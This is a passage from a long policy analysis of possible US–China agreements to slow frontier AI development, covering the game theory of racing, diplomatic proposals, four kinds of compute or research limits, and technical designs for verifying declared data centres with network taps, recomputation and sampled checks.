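A government now does best by holding back if it expects its rival to do the same, since 3 is better than 2. It would then have no reason to cheat, even if it were sure it wouldn't be caught. But if it expects its rival to race, it will still race too, because 1 is better than the 0 it would get by being left behind. Both could therefore race only because each fears the other will. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better when *p* is above 1/2.

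In this version, verification is mainly useful for letting an honest country prove that it is honest. Catching cheats matters less because a country doesn't benefit from cheating. Voluntary openness about data centres, for example, would be more useful than it is in the prisoner's dilemma.

It can still be hard for each government to assure the other that it is holding back. An essay in Lawfare that opposes an AI race warns that the country that comes second could be annihilated in a war with an opponent that had gained overwhelming military dominance. If being left behind scores −10 instead of 0, each government must be more than 11/12 (about 92%) sure that the other is holding back before doing the same.

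The two governments may have different priorities. If Washington fears losing control of AI and Beijing mainly wants the lead, the checks have to be strong enough to deter Beijing from cheating. A slowdown track could help by developing better inspections and by giving officials evidence about how dangerous a lead would be to the country that had it.

### Two plans for starting

The Center for American Progress wanted the American delegation to begin the September talks in just this way, with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face intrusion and time for Chinese questions. It quoted Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, who called honest disclosure "a huge way to influence China". After the briefing the Americans would ask outright whether China was open to developing mechanisms for pacing. If it was, the two sides would work towards five results:

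1. An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns.
2. An agreed definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI, meaning one serious enough to require steps to slow development. It would start narrow and could expand later.
3. A working group with a date for its next meeting, where officials, scientists, companies and safety organisations would compare how each country uses testing and restrictions to pace development.
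4. A joint declaration that research on alignment and control, which aims to keep AI systems doing what people intend, is a public good that both countries should publish.
5. A joint statement by Trump and Xi on the risk of losing control of AI, with a commitment to discuss pacing.

The definition is probably the most important of these and the hardest to get. It borrows language from the conditions Yuyuantantian published in August, so Beijing could accept it without adopting an American idea. It would also create a trigger, and a government that had agreed to one would find it awkward to do nothing once it was met.

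The publication pledge looks easier. The Center argues that it would benefit the United States even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could use American safety methods in models that people worldwide download. The argument is persuasive for methods that only make a model safer, but some control techniques also make a model more useful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cautions that cooperation between rivals has risks that governments should weigh case by case.

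Washington and Beijing agreed, at least formally, on the red phone in September, but according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the resulting dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development.

IFP asks for less. It does not think automated research justifies a slowdown yet, and it does not want either government to promise one. It recommends that the two countries use the dialogue to prepare by developing matching guidelines for managing the risks of automated AI research, including thresholds for unacceptable risk and rules on how closely people must supervise the work. They would also discuss which verification technologies they might use, and whether to inspect each other or have a third party inspect both. As a precedent, IFP cites the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where companies from both countries signed the same set of safety commitments.

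IFP compares writing the guidelines to planning for the "day after" an explosion in capabilities. The plan doesn't have to be followed exactly, since most of its value comes from thinking about the decision in advance. IFP also tries to choose measures that would be useful even if automated research turns out to be safe. For instance, good verification tools would let rival companies confirm that the others were not training models on dangerous virology data.

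IFP's plan is more likely to survive a disagreement about how dangerous AI is, because neither government has to say that it might slow down. But people may put little effort into preparing if there is no political interest. The Center for American Progress suspects that important groups won't work on pacing until at least one of the two governments calls it a possibility.

### "We can't pause"

The Trump administration's main objection is that China would not reciprocate. "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," Bessent said on 8 September, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. He also said, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," as quoted in The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*.

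The first of these remarks is a prediction, and talks could test it. The Center for American Progress notes that Bessent based his refusal on what China would do, so Chinese cooperation might change his mind. A track that only prepared options would not require him to pause anything in the meantime. According to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, he also told a House committee that the administration wanted "the optimal growth rate" for AI, taking account of both innovation and security. That rate could in principle be slower than the fastest one.

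His second remark is harder to answer because it concerns the stakes. If losing the race would end the country, even a small chance of Chinese cheating is intolerable. Trump holds a similar view. Asked in mid-September about the calls for a slowdown, he said that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins", the Los Angeles Times reported. In the game, both men score the lead very high and second place very low, and no inspection system now in prospect is likely to satisfy someone with those scores. The best reply is to dispute the scores, because a country does not gain much by being first to build a system it cannot control. The July incidents are some evidence that American companies could build such a system.

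The administration has also been more willing to restrain American companies than its language suggests. The Center for American Progress points out that the administration used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market for weeks, and that OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of another model. The administration's testing framework exempted Chinese models that anyone can download. These restrictions applied to releases, not development, but they put American companies under limits that their Chinese competitors did not face, which is what opponents of a slowdown say they want to avoid.

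### Beijing's suspicion of containment

China's government has not welcomed the idea either. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay that called for a global slowdown but also for continued restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Two days later the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. According to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*, the ministry wanted countries to develop AI in an "open and inclusive" way. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

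Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described Beijing's view in an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times. If Washington wants China's cooperation on safety while restricting its access to computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" A slowdown that began today would also leave China in second place. Kimmel compares this with nuclear weapons, where China appears to be building towards parity and does not want to negotiate limits while it is behind.

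Advocates can reply that the ministry was responding to an American executive who had tied a slowdown to containment. Washington has not publicly proposed equal limits, so the ministry has not publicly responded to such an offer. The Yuyuantantian post that set Beijing's conditions also raised "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. That seems inconsistent with a refusal to discuss any limits, though the inference rests on a social media account. Kimmel's comparison is more worrying because it concerns what China has done in a similar position. A good answer to it would have to include terms that China could regard as fair.

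### Talking without signing

*AI Dialogue with China*, a paper from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, advises "Talk, But Don't Sign Anything." R Street supports a dialogue and a crisis channel, but it fears that officials who need something to announce at a summit will let the talks drift into binding limits, which the United States would keep and China would not.

R Street gives two historical examples of treaties that failed. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the tonnage of their battleships. The treaty worked for about a decade, until Japan withdrew in 1934 and built as it liked. By R Street's account, this left the others with navies planned around limits that Japan no longer recognised. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, then secretly built one of the largest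 biological weapons programmes in history while the countries that kept their word did not know about it.

The naval case is less damning than R Street suggests. The treaty required two years' notice, so Japan's announcement in December 1934 freed it only at the end of 1936, and its rivals had warning of the change. But two years is a very long time in AI development. A useful notice period would have to be long enough for the other side to catch up but short enough for a government to accept.

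The example of the Biological Weapons Convention supports the advocates as much as it does R Street. The convention had no inspection system, so in the terms of the game the chance of detection was close to zero and cheating was attractive. This is a good argument against signing an agreement before working out the checks, but not against studying the checks, which is all IFP wants the two governments to do for now.

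More fundamentally, R Street argues that the checks can't work, because AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage and nobody could tell a research programme that kept to a treaty from one that broke it. Advocates would answer that computing power is the equivalent. But the computing power needed to reach a given capability keeps falling, perhaps by a factor of ten or more each year, according to figures cited by IFP. At that rate, a fixed cap on the size of a training run would allow, a year later, capabilities that had previously required a run ten times as large. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap or find something else to measure. R Street is right that nobody has yet shown that such limits can be checked, so a binding slowdown agreement would be premature.

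### A technical exchange instead

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, object to negotiating at all. They want government technical experts to meet regularly about a short list of problems, such as cyberattacks, help with making weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Each side would explain how it tests for and reduces these risks, without trading concessions.

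They borrow the word "parallel" from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Their model is the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, since each country would have kept humans in charge whatever the other did. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that American experts could learn from Chinese researchers, who have been inventive with far less computing power, and from Chinese regulators, whose existing system of mandatory registration and testing has not dramatically slowed innovation.

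Parallel action works well for steps that each country would take anyway. If neither country will slow down alone, a long slowdown is not one of those steps. MacCarthy and Schonander rule out either side "restraining AI development only because the other side agrees to do it as well", so their dialogue could not produce a mutual slowdown unless it changed. They accept that the dialogue might change, and that limits on what developers may build or release could come up once the two sides have restored some trust.

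Trust probably does not have to come first. IFP points out that the United States and the Soviet Union verified nuclear agreements with methods that did not depend on trust, and the Center for American Progress argues that self-interest is enough to begin. The first year of a modest slowdown track might look much like the first year of a technical exchange. Experts could treat verification as one more technical problem, and their governments could decide later whether to use the results.

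Both would also face a shortage of suitable people. After the mismatch in Geneva, MacCarthy and Schonander want delegations that combine senior officials with experts. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, neither government has an institution that brings together the necessary skills in testing models, national security, industrial policy and diplomacy.

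### What experienced negotiators think is feasible

Kimmel tried to measure how realistic such talks would be. He polled seven former US officials who took part in official US–China dialogues under Obama, Trump and Biden, and six people involved in Track II talks or AI safety. They rated twelve possible topics for a government dialogue on AI safety from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for value. Feasibility meant the chance of meaningful progress despite the many ways US–China talks fail, and value meant the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

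Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but they disagreed about whether it could work. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance. One was nuclear risk, and the other was using new AI models to find and fix weaknesses in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. Four areas did best when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

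- AI models that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

Kimmel names only these four areas and the software topic, and none of them concerns verification or the pace of development. Either the poll did not ask about those subjects or they did not rank near the top. Elsewhere in the article he is sceptical of both. He calls Plan A, a scenario in which the two countries declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029, "wide-eyed", and says treaties are unlikely in the near term.

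The poll is too small to settle much. If one of the seven former officials changed a rating from 2 to 4, the group's average would rise by almost 0.3 points. Kimmel found the participants through his own contacts and, for the second group, through referrals. None of the former officials was Chinese, so the poll gives no direct evidence of what Beijing would accept. The former officials may also be pessimistic because they remember failed talks, and the Track II participants may be optimistic because their meetings never had to produce a binding agreement.

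Even so, the former officials have experience that most advocates of a slowdown lack. Each government could make progress on either of their two favourites, nuclear safety and software repairs, without falling behind in AI. A slowdown track would ask both governments to consider a step that might make them lose their position in the race, so it would probably have scored lower than either. The results give people who want such a track a reason to begin with joint technical work on verification and leave actual limits until later.

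## What a slowdown agreement could limit

Experts in a slowdown track who began with verification would soon need to know which limit they were verifying. Governments could largely check a cap on electricity with satellite photographs, but to check a limit on AI-run research, an inspector would need to know what a company's computers were working on, and perhaps why. The choice of limit therefore largely determines how closely each government would have to inspect the other's AI industry.

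Four published proposals would each limit something different. One would cap the size of training runs, and another would cap the power supply of new data centres. A third would restrict some AI-run research once it becomes dangerous. The fourth would have both countries declare their computing power and then pause training.

### Converting FLOP into chips and days

A limit written in FLOP is easier to judge when converted into chips and time. A run's length in days is its total FLOP divided by the product of the number of chips, the useful operations each chip performs per second, and the 86,400 seconds in a day.

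If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the top speed of Nvidia's H100 (a common AI chip) in 16-bit arithmetic, it performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 2.9 million chip-days.

| Size of run | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10²⁶ FLOP** | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| **10²⁵ FLOP** | 2.9 days | 29 days | 289 days |
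| **10²⁴ FLOP** | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |

The table assumes that the chips work equally well together in any number, which flatters the largest clusters a little.

### A cap on the size of training runs

The strictest of the four proposals is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Superintelligence here means AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

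The main rule proposed by Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A lower cap of 10²³ FLOP would apply to post-training, the further training that follows a model's first, general stage. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who could examine the code and data. Smaller runs would need no approval. When Scher and colleagues presented the proposal at a conference in 2026, they kept the limits of 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

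These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. By that time, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed limit. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they chose a conservative cap on training compute instead.

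People could keep using existing models, including those whose weights are already public. Chip factories could continue operating under supervision, and the coalition could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars. The main loss would be new general-purpose models better than today's.

A low cap is harder to check from a distance than a high one. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about one with 1,000. On 1,000 chips, a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take almost eight years, by which time the chips would be obsolete, but a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take a month. To verify the lower cap, the parties would need to know about much smaller sites and see what their chips were doing.

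The draft therefore requires owners to place any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared, monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. They assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster than the 16-bit arithmetic in the table above.

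### What better algorithms do to a fixed cap

If researchers discovered training methods that needed a tenth as many operations for the same capability, a model that used to take 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10²⁵, and 10,000 chips could train it in 29 days instead of 289. After a second tenfold gain, it would take 10²⁴ FLOP and no longer exceed the cap. A developer with 1,000 chips could then train it in a month with the inspectors' approval, even though the treaty was meant to prevent such models.

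Small undeclared clusters also become more useful. After one tenfold gain, the owner of 16 chips could match the capability of an old 10²⁴ run in about 73 days instead of two years.

Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a hundredfold reduction takes a little over four years. If the factor were ten, it would take two years. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

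One remedy is to lower the cap, which the draft would let the head of the coalition's technical body do immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it, so either government could keep the cap too high by withholding consent.

The other remedy is to stop the research. Scher and colleagues would ban work that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. They would start with some kinds of machine-learning research and extend the ban if another approach to AI looked dangerous. They expect inspectors to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, and estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research. Inspectors would also allow only approved techniques in medium-sized training runs, so finding an unfamiliar method would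 be evidence of forbidden research.

The research ban makes the cap much more intrusive to enforce. Inspectors can learn little about a mathematician's new idea by counting chips, and questioning thousands of scientists about their work would be unwelcome in both countries. Without the ban, though, the cap would probably be out of date within a few years.

A cap on training also does not cover improvements made at inference. A developer can give an existing model more time to reason, better instructions or more tools without changing its weights, and none of this counts as training under the draft. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if a model can already cause catastrophic harm or automate much of AI research, governments must also control how people run it. They wanted development to stop before that point. The evidence on automated research suggests less time remains to stop it than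 when they wrote.

Post-training is easier to include because it changes the weights, but the compute it uses is hard to count. A run of 10²³ FLOP takes 1,000 chips about three days, and a developer might divide a long programme of improvement into many such runs. Negotiators would have to decide whether to add together the compute from successive runs on the same model, and inspectors would need records going back to the first run.

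### A cap on new data-centre power

The investor Albert Wenger proposed something much simpler before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. In Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, he called for the United States and China to limit how many gigawatts of additional data centres they build, but he gave no number. He argued that AI systems need huge additions of computing power to improve themselves, so even a coarse limit would cause a significant delay.

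This is attractive because outsiders can see most of what they need to check. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, is visible from space and gives off a lot of heat. Wenger thinks such sites are easier to find than uranium enrichment plants. He would also adopt the other parts of nuclear verification. Inspectors would track processors and memory chips as they now track fissile material, and would visit declared sites, sometimes at short notice.

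The cap would still let developers use existing data centres for any purpose, including training. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, drew 1.5 kilowatts, a one-gigawatt site would hold about 670,000 chips. At the speed assumed above, these chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in just over four days. A freeze on construction would therefore not prevent one run of that size at an existing site, but it would limit how many large runs and experiments a country could carry out at once, which matters if progress depends on trying many ideas.

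Operators could also get more computing from the same electricity by replacing old chips. Chips that do twice as much work per watt would double a site's capacity with no new power line. Better algorithms would have the same effect as under a training cap. A company could also move chips from serving customers to training without changing how the building looks, and a builder might divide a large project into several less conspicuous ones. Wenger's accounting of chips would help with some of these problems, but it would require more access than the satellite photographs that make the idea attractive.

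A limit on power could greatly hinder useful AI, because it would not distinguish between a hospital's AI service and a developer's next training run, which both need data centres. IFP criticises a proposed ban on AI data centres because, while it would slow AI research, it would also deny people new computing for solving other problems. Wenger's cap is milder than a ban, but the same criticism applies.

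He replies that businesses are years away from making full use of what current models can do. If so, a few years of slower construction would do them little harm, and AI companies could stop spending so much to keep up with one another. He expects the stock market to fall but prefers that to a worse crash later. The argument would be stronger with an estimate of how much computing customers need, because running existing models for them also takes data centres.

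### A conditional limit on automated research

IFP's if-then rule would limit automated research only after it crossed a risk threshold. A company whose research crossed it would have incentives to move people and chips to other work.

The company could run existing models for more customers or develop new applications like AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It could also do safety research, both on the models themselves and on how society can withstand what new models can do, for example through better defences against hacking.

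This would do the least damage to useful AI and might even increase its supply. IFP wants any preparatory policy to target only serious and irreversible harms, avoid slowing the spread of existing capabilities, and avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. A bilateral agreement would especially need to meet the last condition, because a government would be unlikely to accept a threshold that only its own companies were about to cross.

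IFP has not set any thresholds. It suggests they might depend on how fast the research is going or which capabilities it is meant to improve. It also hopes that agreeing on concrete thresholds could bring together people who disagree about the risk, because someone who doubts that automation will ever go that fast gives up little by accepting a limit on it.

Compliance with such a rule would be almost impossible to observe from outside. AI agents that do research are trained models running inference, like customer-service chatbots, so an observer measuring a building's electricity use could not tell them apart. Even an inspector with the company's records might struggle to classify a project. A team studying why a model makes mistakes could use the results to make it safer, more capable or both, and a company that wanted to avoid the rule would describe the work as safety research.

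Timing is another weakness. If capabilities began to jump every week, a company could go well past a threshold while officials were still checking its figures. The thresholds would have to be set low enough to leave time to measure, report and decide, which would restrict some research that was not yet dangerous.

Incentives might also be too weak. A tax break for shifting chips to serving customers is worth little to a company that believes automated research will put it permanently ahead. Under an agreement with China, each government would need to show the other that its companies had moved their resources, so even an incentive-based domestic policy would require firm and probably intrusive checks.

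### Declaring computing power, then pausing

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published *AI 2040*, the longest of the four proposals. It describes a scenario in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the researchers do not think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, but think they can slow it down enough to prepare.

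The plan begins with each country publicly declaring its computing power as part of a temporary pause in research on AI capabilities, according to *Executive summary*, a blogger's outline of the scenario. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the checks most fully. Its author, Scott Alexander, wrote some of the scenario's text but was giving his own view of it. The two governments would let chip factories sell only to licensed customers and would use sales records to trace chips already sold. They would then move almost all of those chips to data centres that the other side could audit.

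Training would speed up again in the early 2030s, under a ceiling on capability that both governments would raise together. Existing companies would still train models and sell their services. In the mid-2030s the two countries would pause again, when AI was about as capable as the most brilliant people, and use that AI to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Rodriguez and Cox noted in their summary of an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo that this pause could continue indefinitely if the problem remained unsolved.

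Outsiders would see more under Plan A than under the other proposals. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, another account of the interview, describes a rule requiring frontier training centres to publish their activity, including model designs and training methods. Centres that serve customers would stay private. This exception protects ordinary users, but inspectors would face the same problem as under IFP's rule, because a private centre could be running AIs that do research.

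The burden on industry would be heavy. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, published in Astral Codex Ten, lists chip makers, buyers and data-centre operators among those who would have to register and accept inspections. Buyers would also need permission to resell. Scott Alexander considers this ordinary regulation, but companies are not usually required to admit auditors from a rival power.

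An agreement would still miss some chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. If a country had two million chips, the missing 1.5% would be 30,000, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 96 days. The group calculates that a secret project using the missing chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. This is a reason not to let the pause last too long, and better algorithms could shorten the time needed.

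If the agreement collapsed, the result might be worse than if there had been no pause. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* compares computing power that accumulates during a slowdown to dry tinder, because companies that spent five years adding chips without training bigger models could advance very quickly once the limits ended. Plan A would address this by destroying computing power added since the deal, for example with off switches controlled by the rival. Each government would have to trust that the other could not use those switches whenever it chose.

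Participants in the AI Futures Project's online discussion of the Plan A scenario disagreed about how to handle new algorithms. One objected that researchers could discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. This commenter wanted to restrict the spread of such methods and have Chinese officials and researchers constantly present in American laboratories, and American ones in Chinese laboratories. A defender of the plan replied that it already includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress, and that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant asked what would stop both governments from secretly running a dangerous algorithm once their inspectors had seen it.

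That last question also applies to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, because inspectors who look for forbidden methods will learn some of them. A different participant preferred to restrict the supply of computing power and let algorithms improve, and guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years. This approach would make Plan A more like Wenger's cap, with simpler checks and less computing power available if the agreement failed.

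Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan explains how to make computing visible but lacks procedures for making decisions. This gap is serious because, under a moving ceiling, the two governments would need to agree repeatedly on what the latest models could do and whether to allow better ones. With a fixed cap, they could agree on a number once.

### How the four limits compare

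The limit on new power is the easiest for outsiders to observe, but it has the loosest connection to dangerous research. IFP's limit targets the danger most directly, but inspectors would need to know the most about a company's work to check it. The two designs in between would monitor almost all large collections of AI chips, which covers more of the ways to cheat.

Governments could start with a cap on construction, using tools that already exist, while experts develop the checks for a narrower limit on research. The cap would buy less time than its supporters hope if chips and algorithms kept improving, and both governments would have to want the narrower limit enough to replace the cap with it.

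| Limit | What outsiders can observe | Intrusiveness | Effect on useful AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Size of training runs** | Large clusters of chips, but not the size of a run without access to the site | High, because inspectors examine code and data and question researchers | People keep existing models but get few better general ones |
| **New data-centre power** | Construction, power lines and heat | Low at first, higher if inspectors also count chips | Customers and developers compete for scarce computing |
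| **Dangerous automated research** | Almost nothing | High, because inspectors must know the purpose of the work | Small, or positive if companies move chips to customers |
| **Declared computing, then a pause** | Large sites, plus published records of frontier training | Very high, with almost all AI chips under audit | New models arrive later, though the plan's authors expect rapid growth in the 2030s |

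## How declared data centres could be checked

Most of these limits depend on what a data centre's chips have been doing, which nobody can see from outside. A declared data centre is one that a party has reported under an agreement and opened to agreed checks. Inspectors can't rely on the operator's logs alone, because a government that wanted to cheat could tell the operator to falsify them. Many proposals therefore rely on recomputation, in which inspectors rerun a random sample of the logged work on machines they trust and check whether the results match.

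Those machines need the model's weights, its code and the data it was processing to rerun the work, and these are the secrets the operator most wants to protect. Much of the design effort goes into letting a machine examine them without revealing them to the rival government's people.

### One check from start to finish

In June 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a detailed design for equipment that engineers could add to existing data centres, in principle using parts already on the market. Cankaya presents it as a working draft and asks experts to point out mistakes. The design assumes that the operator's government and companies may be conspiring to cheat, and that the inspecting government and its companies may be trying to steal whatever they can.

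Suppose an American company runs the data centre and China is checking it. One customer's request would go through these steps:

1. The company groups its chips into sealed units of perhaps a few hundred, and each unit can communicate with the outside only through monitored fibre-optic cables. The customer's request enters through a cable and the model's reply leaves the same way.
2. A network tap, a small device on the cable, copies the passing data and calculates a hash of each batch. A hash is a short string that changes completely if the data change at all, and nobody can work backwards from it to the data. The tap sends out only the hashes, and both sides store them.
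3. The company keeps the data itself. It recalculates the hashes to make sure the tap has sent nothing else, and writes a manifest stating what each stretch of traffic was, such as a reply to a customer or a file download.
4. Later, Chinese inspectors choose some hashes at random and send their choice into the site over a one-way link. The company must supply the matching data to a sealed audit room on the site. It can't substitute more innocent data, because the hashes wouldn't match.
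5. The audit room holds at least three small clusters of computers: one that the company trusts, one that China trusts and one from a third party. Each cluster reassembles the request and runs the declared model on it again. Software also looks for forbidden work, such as the use of an unapproved model.
6. The clusters compare their results, and a verdict leaves the room only if they agree. If nothing is wrong, the message might contain only the hashes the inspectors asked about.

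If the company can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the check. If the rerun gives a different reply, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, so the two sides have to investigate. They also investigate when the clusters' results differ.

The same procedure could expose hidden work. A secret training run is of little use to the company until its results leave the sealed unit, and to leave they must pass the tap. If the company labels them as replies to customers, rerunning the supposed requests will produce different replies.

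A rerun done honestly can also produce a slightly different result, because AI chips round numbers and the rounding errors depend on the order in which a chip adds the numbers up. Cankaya proposes recording what affects this order, including the type of chip, the software versions and how many requests the chip processed together. A trusted machine can then imitate the original arithmetic exactly. Cankaya has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a small language model, using software not yet designed for speed.

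The inspectors may also want to use the same kind of chip as the operator, because it is faster. But Cankaya concedes in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that it "seems fallible" to catch an operator's lies with the operator's own technology. In the June design, a small computer that the inspectors trust gives the suspect chip the inputs but not the declared answer, so even a rigged chip can't copy it.

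### What each side has to reveal

China's inspectors would receive the hashes, the verdicts and any general labels the company chose to publish. They could probably also estimate how busy the site was from the volume of hashes. The sampled requests, the weights and the code would enter the audit room but not leave it.

The company would also have to accept extensive physical monitoring. The inspecting side would watch the perimeter and track who entered the building and which equipment they touched. It would install sensors that detect suspicious radio signals or sounds but transmit only an alarm.

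China would have to reveal less, though the company could still see which hashes the inspectors had chosen and could use a laboratory to examine the optical parts that control the flow of data. In a two-way agreement, each government would both inspect and be inspected, so Washington would have to decide whether to accept at an American site everything it wanted to install at a Chinese one.

### The parts nobody has tested

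Network taps are ordinary equipment. Cankaya mentions that Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to record traffic on its Frankfurt exchange, and telephone companies use taps for lawful interception. But neither use requires a device that two hostile governments can both rely on.

Cankaya lists several open problems. Nobody has published what traffic enters and leaves an AI data centre, so it is unclear how much of it a rerun could explain. Engineers have not built a hardwired device that removes hidden signals from the traffic. The most advanced version Cankaya knows of ran on a programmable switch, which would be harder to trust. Engineers also have to find a safe way to install and power the taps and audit room.

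Training is harder to monitor than inference. Chips working together on a training run exchange enormous amounts of data, so the sealed unit might have to be as large as the whole cluster. Otherwise, engineers would need to tap the connections inside the cluster. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note by Cankaya last updated in April 2026, estimates that taps on a site's outside connections would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price. Taps on the inside connections would probably have to be introduced gradually. A cap on training runs would therefore depend on either very large sealed units or inside taps, which are less developed than outside ones.

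### How many checks are enough

Inspectors could rerun only a sample of a site's recorded work. Suppose that 1% of the work segments in the records are false and inspectors check 300 segments at random. The chance that none of the 300 is false is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment.

This assumes that a check always recognises a false segment. If the checks recognise only half of those they land on, each check has a 0.5% chance of exposing the cheating. The chance of catching at least one falls to 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%. More generally, if a share *p* of the segments is false and a check recognises a false one with probability *r*, then *n* checks catch at least one with probability

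1 − (1 − *pr*)ⁿ.

| Checks | 1% false, all recognised | 1% false, half recognised | 0.1% false, all recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | 63% | 39% | 10% |
| **300** | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| **1,000** | More than 99.9% | 99% | 63% |
| **3,000** | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 95% |

In the game used earlier to show how checks deter cheating, a country that valued a secret lead at 10 would comply only if the chance of detection exceeded 7/9, or about 78%. One round of 300 checks that detect half of the false segments gives about the same chance, so that country would be almost indifferent between cheating and complying. A 95% chance would deter any country that valued the lead at less than about 42.

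The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the site, so sampling suits very large data centres. But a 1% violation matters more at a large site. At a site with 100,000 chips, 1% of the work is the output of 1,000 chips, far too little for a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP but enough for one of 10²⁴ in about a month. A sampling rate that is ample for enforcing a high cap could therefore be too low for a strict one.

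Repeated checks make cheating much easier to detect. If inspectors made 300 checks a day and recognised half the false segments they checked, an operator who falsified 1% of segments would have about a 1 in 37,000 chance of going undetected for a week. But this assumes that inspectors miss false segments at random. If the operator has found a trick that fools the test every time, *r* is zero and no number of checks will help.

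The formula also assumes that the records cover all the work done at the site, that the operator fixed them before knowing which segments the inspectors would choose, and that false segments are spread through them. The last assumption can fail because an operator might join pieces of different training runs and present them as one, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out. Each piece would pass a rerun, and only the joins would be false. If a record of 10,000 segments had one false join, 300 random checks would have only a 3% chance of finding it. Inspectors would therefore also need tests that take little enough computing to run on every segment.

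Faults could also make an honest site fail a check. If this happened once in every 10,000 checks, a site checked 300 times a day would produce about 11 false alarms a year. Cankaya wants the governments to agree in advance on a procedure for telling faults from cheating, with a little more disclosure at each stage. Without one, a party caught cheating could blame a malfunction, or the agreement could collapse because a real malfunction was mistaken for cheating.

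### Power meters

Recomputation can show that a declared job was real, but the site may also have had time to do other work. Power meters could help inspectors judge whether the declared jobs account for everything the chips did. If an operator reported that its chips were idle all night but the meters showed them drawing full power, the inspectors would know to question the report.

Most cases would be less obvious. Baker and colleagues explain that an AI chip may use anything from less than 1% to about 90% of its computing capacity, depending on the job and how well the software is written, so inspectors can't convert electricity use directly into FLOP. They would need a good estimate of how much power and time each declared job should take, and an operator could declare wasteful programs to make the total look right.

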